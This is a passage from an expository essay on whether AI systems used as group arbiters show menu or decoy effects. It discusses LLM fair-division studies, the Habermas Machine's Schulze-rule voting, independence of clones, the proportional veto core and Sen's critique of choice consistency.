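Here *s* is the share of profiles with any switch, 0.15, and *g* is the gap between the two directions, 0.05. The expression in square brackets is about 21.6, and its square is about 470. With 470 profiles, the tester would expect about 47 switches towards the target and 24 away. The difference, 23, divided by the square root of the total, 71, is 2.7, which is above the threshold of 1.96.

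In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) recommend either this simple version of the test or a slightly more cautious "mid-*p*" version. They advise against the version usually called exact because it misses too many real effects.

The full test needs 11,280 responses per model. A tester with less money could test each profile in only one order, spread the six orders evenly across the profiles, and collect 1,880 responses per model. Testing the same profile in more orders makes its result more reliable but doesn't replace testing more profiles, because the ratings stay the same.

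The number of profiles needed also depends on how often a model's answers change between reruns. Claude's single answers changed on 20.4% of Du's reruns, more than the 15% switch rate assumed above. If each model's total switch rate matched its rerun rate and the gap between the two directions was still five percentage points, the cheaper version would need about 250 profiles for GPT, 310 for Qwen and 640 for Claude. Detecting a gap half as large would take about four times as many profiles.

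These calculations treat every profile as equally informative, but some are more informative than others. GPT chose the additive winner on 95.5% of the random profiles, so a decoy for that winner could hardly increase its share. A decoy's influence is easiest to detect on profiles where the model is close to indifferent. A tester can find these with a preliminary run, as Rajput and colleagues did when they limited their main measurement to close decisions. The result would then describe only close cases, not how often the model switches in general.

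### Testing extreme options separately

A chooser rarely has a reason to pick a dominated option, but an extreme one may be somebody's favourite. In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, people chose dominated gambles in 2% of trials and extreme gambles, which the researchers had made about as attractive as the others, in 27%. Testing the two types separately also helps distinguish between rules, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule responds to extreme options but not to dominated ones.

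In Du's published profile, the only whole-number rating for an option more extreme than C is (0,10), which would tie with C under the additive rule. The council's plans A, rated (90,40), and B, rated (60,60), work better. One menu can add plan E, rated (100,10), and the other a plan rated (30,80), as in the two-menu test for a compromise effect.

The additive rule picks A from both menus, and Least Misery picks B from both. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the middle plan each time, which is A in the first menu and B in the second. A language model that makes the same choices could be following that rule or showing a compromise effect. If it is following the rule, its answers should change when the tester alters a group's best available result, but not when the tester alters the extreme plan's other score.

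The frequent choices of extreme options also complicate the analysis. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, recommend calculating the target's share of the choices between target and competitor on each menu, then averaging the two shares. Suppose a chooser picks the target 30 times and the competitor 20 times on one menu, then the target 10 times and the competitor 15 times on the other. The target's shares are 60% and 40%, so the average is 50% and there is no overall effect. Pooling the counts first gives 40 out of 75, or 53%, which looks like a small effect. Several earlier studies used the pooled figure, and Katsimpokis and colleagues reached partly different conclusions when they reanalysed five published experiments.

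### Letting the model return a shortlist

A test for property beta must let the model report ties. Suppose the model returns both C and D from the mirror menu but only D from the original. If it satisfied alpha, it would also return both when they were the only options, and beta would then require it to return both or neither from the original menu. So it must violate alpha or beta, and the tester can find out which by offering it only C and D.

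An arbiter that returns all undominated options would pass this part of the test, because it would return C and D from both menus. Du's models did something similar in the retained condition when they presented one option for each approach. A useful follow-up would check whether they still present the same two options on the mirror menu.

Another variation concerns options that are no longer available. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) distinguishes two requirements for a planner who combines people's preferences. The first, *menu independence*, is that removing alternatives doesn't change how the planner evaluates the rest. The second is that preferences about alternatives outside the menu have no influence.

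The mirror menu tests the first. To test the second, the tester can write two prompts that offer only C and D. One prompt keeps the ratings of B and E and the other keeps those of F and G, each with a note that those two options have been withdrawn.

### Naming the rule

If the council tells the AI system to use the additive, Nash product or Least Misery rule, a decoy should have no effect, because these rules score each option using only its own ratings. The 1,500 correct answers in Du's test show that the three models can follow two of these rules with five options. Random profiles usually contain dominated options, and none of these options led a model to a wrong answer.

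This is still indirect evidence, because Du didn't compare the same profile with different decoys. The mirror test should therefore include a condition in which the tester names the rule. If the decoys affect a model's choices only when the tester leaves the rule open, they probably affect how the model weighs the two people's interests rather than its ability to read the ratings.

Longer menus may cause ordinary mistakes even when the rule is clear. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) gave four small models a named rule and between 10 and 400 ratings. Overall accuracy ranged from 56% for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 to 83% for Phi-4. The models applied Least Misery correctly in only 58% of cases, the lowest of the four rules tested. All four models got worse from 100 ratings onwards.

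Prompt design made a large difference on long lists. With 200 ratings, Phi-4 was right 53% of the time when the prompt grouped the ratings by item and 24% when it grouped them by person. On menus of 50 items, adding three worked examples raised its accuracy from 57% to 85%. Asking for an explanation raised it by only two percentage points.

These models are much weaker than the ones Du tested, but Du's profiles contained only ten ratings each. Two groups scoring 200 proposals would produce 400 ratings. Once the council has the scores and a rule, a spreadsheet can apply the rule without these errors.

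Naming Borda or Kalai–Smorodinsky doesn't remove the menu effects that belong to those rules.

Naming a rule also does not resolve the original disagreement. On Du's profile, the additive rule gives the first person 1 and the second person 9, while Least Misery gives each of them 4. The two people may find it just as hard to agree on a rule as on an option, particularly if both can work out which option each rule would produce.

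Two people with conflicting ratings could let an AI system pick the rule for combining them, but that may bring the menu effect back. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) describes a system that applies six rules to a group's ratings. A language model trained on human judgments of fairness, satisfaction and consensus predicts how people would judge each result, and the system recommends the one with the best predicted score. In a study with 284 participants, its recommendations got the highest average score for consensus.

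The language model in this system receives the whole table of ratings when it evaluates each result. A decoy could therefore make D look fairer and lead the system to prefer Least Misery to the additive rule, even though the decoy doesn't change what either rule selects. The same could happen if the council chose its rule after reading the list of plans. To prevent this, the council would have to choose the rule before anyone submitted a plan, when the families and the older residents didn't yet know which rule would help them.

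## Dividing goods with and without a list of allocations

A council that distrusts the submitted plans could ask the AI system to draft a compromise itself. Every possible plan is then on the menu, but the system considers only those it comes up with. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, had language models divide goods among people who valued them differently, either by writing their own division or by picking one from a list. Two of the models favoured quite different divisions depending on which they were asked to do.

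The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all of which are now old. Each model answered each problem 100 times. The models couldn't split a good, but they could throw one away. Ten of the problems came from a 2007 questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe, so the models' answers to those could be compared with people's.

### Four standards for a fair division

Hosseini and Khanna illustrate the standards with three goods and two people. Goods 1, 2 and 3 are worth 45, 20 and 35 to the first person, and 35, 40 and 25 to the second. The value of several goods is the sum of their separate values.

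| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | Good 2 | (45,40) | Envy-free |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | (35,35) | Equitable |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | (45,65) | Maximin |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | (80,40) | Welfare-maximising |

- An *envy-free* division gives nobody a reason to prefer another person's share. In the first row, each person values their own good above the other's. In the third, the first person has 45 but would value the other share at 55.
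- An *equitable* division makes the gap between the best-off and worst-off person as small as possible. It is perfectly equal if the gap is zero.
- A *maximin* division makes the worst-off person's value as high as possible, as the Least Misery rule does.
- A *welfare-maximising* division has the highest total, as under the additive rule.

None of these standards makes the comparison between two divisions depend on a third. For instance, an arbiter that always picked the division with the smallest gap would follow a fixed ranking and satisfy property alpha.

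The council's table of scores doesn't contain enough information to determine whether a division is envy-free. In one of the questionnaire's problems, two divisions give three people the same values, (40, 52, 52), but only one is envy-free. Respondents proposed the envy-free division more than twice as often as the other.

The equal division in the example is dominated, since each of the other three is better for both people. Hosseini and Khanna later gave the models lists of options for five problems, and four of the lists included a division that dominated the equal one. An arbiter that deleted dominated options to guard against decoys would therefore delete the equal division, which some people consider the fairest. In one problem with four goods, 32.6% of the human respondents proposed the equal division, more than proposed any other.

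### Writing a division and picking one

When the models wrote their own divisions, they met the equitable standard far less often than people did. The table shows the percentage of answers that met each standard across the ten questionnaire problems. An answer can meet several standards at once.

| Standard | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
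| Equitable | 30.7 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Envy-free | 43.8 | 40.9 | 51.1 | 38.6 | 25.8 |
| Maximin | 34.4 | 33.3 | 24.1 | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| Welfare-maximising | 12.4 | 24.3 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 36.2 |

In the problem where 32.6% of people proposed the equal division, GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. In another problem, where the models could use five units of money to even out the shares, 55% of people found the equal division, while GPT-4o found it in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2% and the other two models in none.

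Hosseini and Khanna then gave the models four or five options for each of five problems and asked them to choose the fairest. Most options were the divisions people had proposed most often. The list showed only who got what, so the models still had to work out the values.

Choosing from a list moved GPT-4o and Claude towards equal division, and Gemini towards the highest total welfare. With a list, GPT-4o chose the equal division more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude chose it more than 70% of the time in every problem except the one with money. Gemini chose it in less than 2% of its answers and Llama in less than 1%. In all five problems, Gemini most often chose the welfare-maximising division, which it had only occasionally proposed without a list.

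### Lists without an equal division

For two of the problems, Hosseini and Khanna also made lists in which every option was clearly unequal. The table gives the percentage of answers for each option.

| Values to the three people | Gap | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Four goods* | | | | | |
| (45,45,25) | 20 | 89 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| (48,45,25) | 23 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
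| (47,48,20) | 28 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| (52,48,20) | 32 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| (92,45,20) | 72 | 0 | 14 | 93 | 73 |
| *Three goods and money* | | | | | |
| (35,35,45) | 10 | 53 | 43 | 0 | 14 |
| (30,40,45) | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (30,40,50) | 20 | 46 | 23 | 64 | 31 |
| (25,45,50) | 25 | 0 | 29 | 8 | 8 |
| (25,40,55) | 30 | 0 | 5 | 28 | 46 |

GPT-4o and Claude chose the allocation with the smallest gap most often on both lists, though Claude did so in only 43% of answers when money was involved. GPT-4o's choice of (45,45,25) in 89% of answers is remarkable, because that allocation differs from (48,45,25) only in throwing away a good worth 3 to the first person, which helps nobody.

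The order of the list could explain part of the pattern. Hosseini and Khanna number these options from the least to the most unequal, and if the prompts used the same order, a model that tended to pick the first item would look averse to inequality. That tendency can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4o chose the third option on the money list 46% of the time.

These lists don't test property alpha, because Hosseini and Khanna removed the equal division, which GPT-4o and Claude had mostly chosen. They also replaced every other division on the standard list for the four-good problem, and all but one on the standard list for the money problem, to make the unequal lists.

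Their results suggest two proper tests. One is to delete the last three options on the four-good list, which GPT-4o never chose, and ask again. Under regularity, neither remaining option's share can fall. Since the two shares already total 100%, the 89:11 split would have to stay the same apart from random variation.

The money list happens to contain a decoy, (30,40,45). Its target, (30,40,50), dominates it, but (35,35,45) doesn't, because it gives the second person less. The four models chose the decoy once in 400 answers. GPT-4o was almost evenly split between the target and (35,35,45), which makes this list a good place to look for an attraction effect, but Hosseini and Khanna didn't run it without the decoy.

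### Finding an equal division and preferring one

Taken at face value, Claude's answers to the standard four-good problem violate regularity. Each good can go to one of three people or be thrown away, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible divisions. Without a list, Claude wrote the division worth (47,48,43) in 77% of its answers. The list of five also included that division, but Claude chose the equal one, worth (45,45,45), more than 70% of the time. The share of (47,48,43) must have fallen below 30% when the options were cut from 256 to five.

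This is a menu effect only if Claude considered the equal division when it wrote its own, and it may well not have. Hosseini and Khanna also told the models to find a division that everyone valued equally. GPT-4o succeeded in 16% of attempts with the three-good example, 13% with this four-good problem, 3% with a six-good problem and 37% with the money problem. The other models never exceeded 12%. Yet when told to maximise the total in the three-good example, every model succeeded at least 88% of the time.

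A model can maximise the total by giving each good in turn to whoever values it most, but to divide the goods equally it has to compare whole shares. In the four-good problem, nobody gets their favourite good in the equal division. The first person gets a good worth 45 instead of one worth 47, the second gets one worth 45 instead of 48, and the third gets two lesser goods worth 25 and 20. In their explanations, the models hand out goods one by one to people who value them highly, which leads away from the equal division.

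They also made arithmetic mistakes. In one answer, GPT-4o had given the three people 47, 48 and 20, and then gave the last good to the person with 47, wrongly reasoning that this person had the least.

Showing the models a worked example of another problem raised the share of equal divisions in the four-good problem to 44% for Claude and 28% for GPT-4o. In a similar problem, the example made no real difference, and the shares were 0% for Claude and 3% for GPT-4o.

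So much of the contrast probably comes from the difficulty of finding an equal division. A tester could measure how much by giving a model the same problem in three ways:

1. The model may write any division.
2. The model may write any division, and the prompt includes the five listed ones as examples.
3. The model must choose one of the five.

Versions 1 and 2 permit the same options, but version 2 removes the need to find the equal division. If the model divides the goods equally much more often in version 2, that would suggest it had difficulty finding the equal division in version 1. The model sees the same five divisions in versions 2 and 3, so a further jump in version 3 would mean that the restriction itself matters, which is a menu effect. Merely mentioning an example can also influence a model, so the tester should add a version of the second prompt that leaves out the equal division.

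For the three-good example, the tester could list all 27 possible divisions. The model would then have the same options as when it writes its own division, but it wouldn't have to come up with them itself. However, models may handle a list of 27 less reliably than a list of five.

Hosseini and Khanna's two prompts also differed in wording. Only the writing prompt told the models that there were no correct or incorrect answers. In another test, the researchers kept the options but added each one's values and an explanation of the standards it met. Llama's most frequent choice then switched to an equal division in four of the five problems.

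The word "fairest" adds a further complication because the model must interpret it. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) found in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* that the best way to make a model apply a particular standard is to state it as a mathematical objective without mentioning fairness. Otherwise, the model mixes the standard with its own interpretation of fairness.

### Newer models and what their testers varied

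In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested models as recent as GPT-5.6 Terra, but made each one a recipient in the division. The model usually played one of four pirates sharing ten items, and it judged the share it had received. Han and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of 150 people.

GPT-5.6 Terra accepted every envy-free division, while people accepted 81% of them. It accepted 47% of *proportional* divisions, in which everyone gets at least a quarter of the total value by their own valuation, compared with 66% for people. Some divisions guaranteed only the *maximin share*, the most that a person could be sure of getting by splitting the items into four piles and receiving the worst one. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted less than 1% of these, compared with 46% for people. Envy evidently has a large effect on this model's decisions, but it might decide differently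 as an outsider with nothing to gain.

One of Han and colleagues' changes altered the available answers. Some prompts asked whether the share was acceptable, yes or no, while others asked whether the model wanted to keep its share or swap with one of the three other pirates. People found their share acceptable 73% of the time but kept it only 31% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra found its share acceptable 30% of the time and kept it 26% of the time, while the older DeepSeek-R1 found its share acceptable 25% of the time but kept it 46% of the time.

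Han and colleagues regard these as two different decisions rather than one decision worded two ways. Somebody can consistently find a share acceptable and still want a better one, so the difference doesn't violate alpha. A menu test would have kept the swap question and added or removed a pirate whose share nobody wanted.

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models each act as the mayor of a small town and assign paid tasks to 12 recipients over about 100 rounds. The recipients were smaller language models of varying ability, so giving most of the work to a few of them could produce good results at low cost. They measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, so 1 means every recipient got the same number of tasks.

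Shi and colleagues kept the same 12 recipients and varied only the instructions, by limiting the length of the mayor's answers or by adding an incentive or an appeal to fairness. Promising rewards for equality and threatening penalties for inequality each raised fairness by an average of 0.08, while shorter answers generally lowered it. A mayor's choices can therefore shift a good deal even when the menu is fixed.

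| Study | What the researchers changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | A keep-or-swap question instead of "acceptable?" | The answers available, and the question |
| Han and colleagues | Details of the others' shares, or of how the others valued them | Information |
| Han and colleagues | "Fair" for "acceptable", refugees for pirates, a generous or selfish persona | Wording |
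| Shi and colleagues | Length limits, rewards, threats and appeals | Instructions |

Newer models still have trouble both finding a good division and recognising one. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two other models problems such as assigning houses to people or matching two groups. These problems had objectively valid answers, unlike a question about the fairest division. The models sometimes picked an invalid option from a list that contained a valid one. Often they appeared to aim for one standard but chose an option that failed to meet it.

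Adding "none of the above" to the lists raised average accuracy, although the models seldom chose it. This would be a menu effect if the models had become better at choosing among the original options. But some lists contained no valid option, so accuracy could also have risen because the models chose "none of the above" for a few of those lists.

Hosseini and colleagues also let the models write and run code. This helped, largely because on small problems the programs could try every possibility. A council dividing four goods among three groups could likewise have a program list all 256 divisions and calculate what each one is worth to each group. The council would then know that the system hadn't missed the equal division, but it would still have to decide which of the 256 to show the system.

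## The Habermas Machine and the choice among group statements

Although a program can list all 256 ways to divide four goods, it can't list every statement that a group might endorse. An AI system that drafts a group's common position therefore has to write the menu as well as choose from it. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

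### From opinions to a group statement

The system and the group take turns:

1. Each member of a group, usually of five people, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the 16.
4. The software counts the predicted rankings as votes, using a method called the Schulze rule, and keeps the winner.
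5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four statements. The members rank these four themselves, and the Schulze rule picks the winner.
6. The members criticise the winning statement. The system writes new statements in response, the members vote again, and each member says whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

According to *habermas machine*, an online explainer that draws on the paper's supplement, the second model scores each statement separately, using the question, one member's opinion and the statement's text. If so, any menu effect in the simulated vote has to come from the Schulze rule.

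Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and a cash incentive, not professionals. Agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the shares of members on each side of the question, also rose by about eight percentage points. It didn't rise when people only read each other's opinions.

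*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that these results can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model found wording that nobody minded. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that the simulated vote contributed most to the statements' popularity. They also acknowledge that the original design prevented exact repeats among the candidates but did nothing else to make them varied or representative. If all 16 candidates lean towards the families, the winning statement will too, even if the count is perfectly fair.

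### How the Schulze rule picks a winner

The Schulze rule first compares every pair of statements by majority vote. If one statement beats all the others, it wins. A more complicated step handles cycles, in which every statement loses to at least one other.

*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) uses a 12-voter election to show how this works. Here are the ballots, with the candidates renamed.

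| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | X | X′ | Y | Z |
| 2 | X′ | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | Y | Z | X′ | X |
| 3 | Z | X′ | X | Y |

With X′ left out for now, X beats Y by 8 votes to 4, Y beats Z by 9 to 3, and Z beats X by 7 to 5. The margins are four, six and two.

The rule then compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is its smallest margin. The chain from X to Z through Y has margins of four and six, so its strength is four. Z's direct victory over X has a strength of only two, so X ranks above Z. X's direct victory over Y has a strength of four, while Y's chain to X through Z has a strength of two, so X also ranks above Y and wins.

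If the losing statement Y is removed, Z beats X by 7 to 5 and becomes the winner. The Schulze rule therefore violates property alpha, and an unchosen statement can determine which of two others the group adopts. This happens only when the majority preferences form a cycle, because a statement that beats every other one still does so after any of the others are removed.

### What independence of clones guarantees

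With X′ back in the set, every voter ranks it next to X, so the two are what voting theorists call *clones*. Voters can still prefer one clone to the other, and here nine of the 12 prefer X′.

Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, X would beat Y five to four without X′. With X′ on the ballot, X's five votes split three to two and Y wins with four. Under the Schulze rule, X wins without X′, and X′ wins when it is on the ballot, because it beats X and has the same wins and losses against Y and Z as X does.

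Options are clones if every voter ranks them together, with no other option between them. Under a voting rule that satisfies *independence of clones*, adding or removing a clone doesn't change whether one of the clones wins, or whether any other option does. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues chose such a rule so that similar statements wouldn't split the vote. A group also gains nothing by submitting 20 copies of its favourite statement, provided everyone ranks the copies together.

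The guarantee doesn't cover which clone wins. In another of Berker and colleagues' examples, the Schulze rule returns a tie between two clones even though voters prefer one of them by eight to seven. Two drafts of a council statement might differ only in a sentence promising to review the minibus service after a year, and the older residents could care a great deal about that sentence. Berker and colleagues study a stricter condition, *composition consistency*, which requires the result to be the same as if the voters had first chosen among sets of clones and then voted within the winning set.

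The guarantee also requires every voter to rank the clones together, and a small exception can matter. Suppose 101 residents vote on three statements. X beats Y by 53 to 48, Y beats Z by 52 to 49, and Z beats X by 51 to 50. X wins because its loss to Z is the narrowest defeat in the cycle.

Somebody then adds X′, a rewording of X that beats X by 60 to 41. All but two residents rank X′ next to X. The other two rank the statements X, Z, X′, Y, so Z beats X′ by 53 to 48. Z now has a chain through X′ to X with a strength of five, while X's chain back to Z has a strength of three, so Z wins. If those two residents had also ranked X′ next to X, X′ would have won.

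Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, proved that this weakness is general. With four or more candidates, none of the three clone-independent rules in the study, including the Schulze rule, can guarantee protection against near-clones, however few voters separate them. But in data from Scottish elections, figure skating and small deliberating juries, removing one of two similar candidates changed the result less often the closer they were to being clones.

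Language models readily produce near-copies. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user's AI agent writes opinions, proposes group statements and ranks other agents' proposals. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase.

Habermolt also uses the Schulze rule, but it places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until the agents next update their rankings. If an agent ranks the leading statement first, a copy of that statement therefore starts halfway down the agent's list. The two don't count as clones under the voting rule until the agents have moved the copy next to the original.

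### One vote or two rounds

The Habermas Machine never puts all its candidates to a single vote. Before the members first vote, it can write 64 statements in four batches of 16, but the members see only the winner of each batch. If the Schulze rule satisfied path independence, this batching wouldn't affect the final winner, but it doesn't. The 12-voter election is an example if its four statements are split into two batches of two.

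| Batches | Batch winners | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| X and X′; Y and Z | X′ and Y | X′ |
| X and Y; X′ and Z | X and Z | Z |
| X and Z; X′ and Y | Z and X′ | Z |

X′ wins a single vote on all four statements, but Z wins under two of the three ways to divide them into batches. In both cases Y, the only statement that could have beaten Z, loses in the first round. In the Habermas Machine, random sampling determines which statements share a batch, so the group's result could depend on chance even if the model wrote the same 64 statements every time.

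Two rounds of voting and a single vote pick the same winner whenever one statement beats each of the others by a majority, because that statement wins both its batch and the final. How often the machine's elections lack such a statement has to be measured. The experimental data are public, so a researcher could rerun the members' votes, removing each losing statement in turn, and count how often the winner changes.

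A more basic difference is that the first round uses predicted votes and the second uses real ones. If the second model gets the older residents' opinions wrong, a statement they would all have ranked first may lose in its batch. They can't correct the mistake by voting, because they never see the statement.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest adding rounds to handle large groups. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and then one for everybody. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But this method divides the voters as well as the statements, so how residents are assigned to tables could also affect the outcome.

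### Ninety-nine neutral statements and an insult

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) think that independence of clones is the wrong aim for a system that seeks common ground (*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*). Suppose the language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and the voters regard the neutral ones as interchangeable. A clone-independent rule, such as the Schulze rule, gives the 99 together no more weight than a single neutral statement. If 51% of voters prefer the insulting statement to the neutral ones, the Schulze rule picks it.

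Majority rule would do the same if the menu contained only one neutral statement and the insult. Chooi and colleagues object that the other 98 statements make no difference, even though they show how unusual the insulting one is.

One proposal is to use the *proportional veto core*, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It lets every group of voters block some statements, in proportion to the group's size. A group that makes up a share *t* of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of other statements, making up more than 1 − *t* of the menu, to that statement. For example, the members of a group with 30% of the voters must all prefer the same set of more than 70% of the menu to the statement they want to block. The core consists of every statement that no group can block, and *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) notes that it is never empty.

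In an example from *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025), two voters rank three options in opposite orders. Each voter is half the electorate and prefers two thirds of the options to their last choice, so each can block that choice, and only the middle option is left.

The core also works with groups of unequal size. Suppose ten statements propose spending 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the council's money on the playground. Six of ten residents want to spend as much as possible, and the other four want to spend as little as possible.

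- The six can block a statement if they prefer at least five others to it, so they can block everything up to 50%.
- The four can block a statement if they prefer at least seven others to it, so they can block everything from 80% upwards.

The core contains only the 60% and 70% statements. The Schulze rule would pick 100%, because six of the ten residents rank it first.

Any group with more than 1% of the voters can block the insult if its members prefer all 99 neutral statements to it, so a 49% minority could easily do so.

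Chooi and colleagues' method for finding a statement in the core starts with the AI writing a large number of statements. Randomly chosen voters then take turns striking out the remaining statement they like least, until one is left. The method needs no more votes for a million people than for a thousand.

The AI can't write every possible statement, so Chooi and colleagues allow some slack, ε. A group can then block a statement only if it prefers more than 1 − *t* + ε of everything the AI might write. They prove that at least a share ε of the AI's output consists of statements that nobody can block under this looser test. The chance that *m* random statements include none of them is therefore at most (1 − ε)^*m*. A sample of 16 statements has at least a 95% chance of including an unblockable one if the slack is 17 percentage points, and a sample of 64 has the same chance if the slack is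 about five points. Identifying the unblockable statement can take many more samples.

### How the voting rules scored

Chooi and colleagues scored several methods by the smallest slack at which no group could block the chosen statement, so lower scores are better. For each of six political topics, a language model played 100 people with varied backgrounds, wrote one statement for each and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The researchers applied the voting rules to only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements but calculated the scores from all 100. The table gives the average slack in percentage points.

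| Method | Abortion | Electoral college | Healthcare | Policing | Environment | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto method | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Borda | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Plurality | 8.65 | 4.60 | 1.58 | 2.68 | 1.42 | 1.28 |
| New statement by a GPT model that saw the rankings | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
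| Random statement | 6.09 | 1.08 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.72 |

The veto method did best on every topic, as expected, because the test measured the property the method is designed to achieve. Plurality did worse than choosing at random. The Schulze rule did much better than plurality and was never much more than one point from the core, so using a majoritarian rule did little harm with these voters. It also beat the GPT model's own statements on four of the six topics.

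AI-written statements did much worse when all the simulated voters were conservatives. Chooi and colleagues report that on abortion the GPT model's statements averaged 19.8 points even though the model was given the rankings, which was worse than the 17.5 for a random statement and the 0.13 for the veto method. When the model was given descriptions of the voters instead, its average was 10.7 on abortion and below one point on every other topic. An AI system that writes a single compromise without a vote may therefore serve a group poorly if the group's views are far from those the system predicts.

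The participants were simulated, and the researchers didn't run the Habermas Machine itself. The menu also had exactly one statement per person, so no side could add extra ones. The scores are evidence about protecting minorities from an unpopular choice, but not about resisting a group that submits dozens of copies.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found evidence from real groups that minorities influenced the result. In their analysis of the texts, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial group statements, matching the minority's average share of members, and 0.36 in the revised statements. Chooi and colleagues reply that these weights are averages, whereas the veto core protects a minority in every vote.

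### Ignoring duplicates or counting them

The veto core's protection depends on what else is on the menu. If someone deletes 98 of the 99 neutral statements, the remaining one is only half of the menu. The 49% minority can block the insult only if it prefers more than 51% of the menu to it, so the minority loses its veto even though nobody's opinion of the insult has changed.

The council's original plans show the same dependence. If the families and the older residents each make up half the electorate, neither group can block either plan when the menu contains only A and B, so both plans are in the core. When an official adds plan D, the families can block B because they prefer A and D, two thirds of the menu, to B. The older residents can block D, which leaves only A. This attraction effect follows directly from the definition of the core. The Schulze rule returns a tie between A and B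 with or without D, so it avoids this effect but doesn't settle the council's choice.

Chooi and colleagues accept this dependence because they treat the menu as a sample from a source that the voters consider fair. If a fair source writes neutral statements 99% of the time, that frequency is a reason to give those statements weight. They say the source must be broadly acceptable to the voters, and suggest using either an AI model trained for the purpose or one that writes from the viewpoint of randomly chosen voters.

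If the statements don't come from a fair source, counting duplicates favors whoever produces the most. Suppose a supporter of the playground adds five rewordings of the 100% statement to the ten budget statements, making 15 in total, and everybody ranks them just below the original. The six residents who want a larger playground can now block everything up to 80%, while the other four can block only the rewordings. The core moves from 60% and 70% to 90% and 100%. The rewordings would not change the Schulze rule's result, but that result already gave the majority everything it wanted.

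The safer approach therefore depends partly on who writes the statements. On Habermolt, users' agents can submit their own, so ignoring duplicates removes an obvious way to cheat. Members of a Habermas Machine group can't add statements directly, and most duplicates probably come from the language model's habits. Counting duplicates would protect a minority from a rare insult, but it would also let those habits affect how much each group can block. A council could limit this effect by having the AI write one statement for each resident, as in Chooi and colleagues' experiment, provided the AI represented all the residents about equally well.

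Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, try to avoid a vote on finished statements, which they argue can give control of the agenda to the model that wrote them. Their system builds a statement one word or part of a word at a time. A separate language model stands in for each participant and scores the possible continuations, and the system searches for the best text under the Least Misery rule. By this measure, its statements served the worst-off participant better than the Habermas Machine's did. To keep the search manageable, a general language model can first narrow the options to a few likely continuations, in which case an AI system still writes a short menu at every step.

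## When a recommendation may rightly depend on what else was available

An arbiter that follows either the proportional veto core or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can change its recommendation when an option is added, even if that option isn't chosen, and still be working as intended. Whether such a change is a fault depends on what the arbiter is supposed to achieve.

In 1993 Amartya Sen called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused". He had come to think that neither property alpha nor any condition like it can show whether a set of choices is consistent unless we know something beyond the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

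### Apples, cake and tea

Sen gives examples of people who violate alpha for reasons most of us would accept. In one, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the bowl or take nothing. She wants the apple but takes nothing, because it would be rude to leave none for the others. If there were two apples, she would take one. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, write *x* for taking nothing and *y* and *z* for the two apples, so that *C*({*x*, *y*}) = {*x*} but *C*({*x*, *y*, *z*}) = {*y*}.

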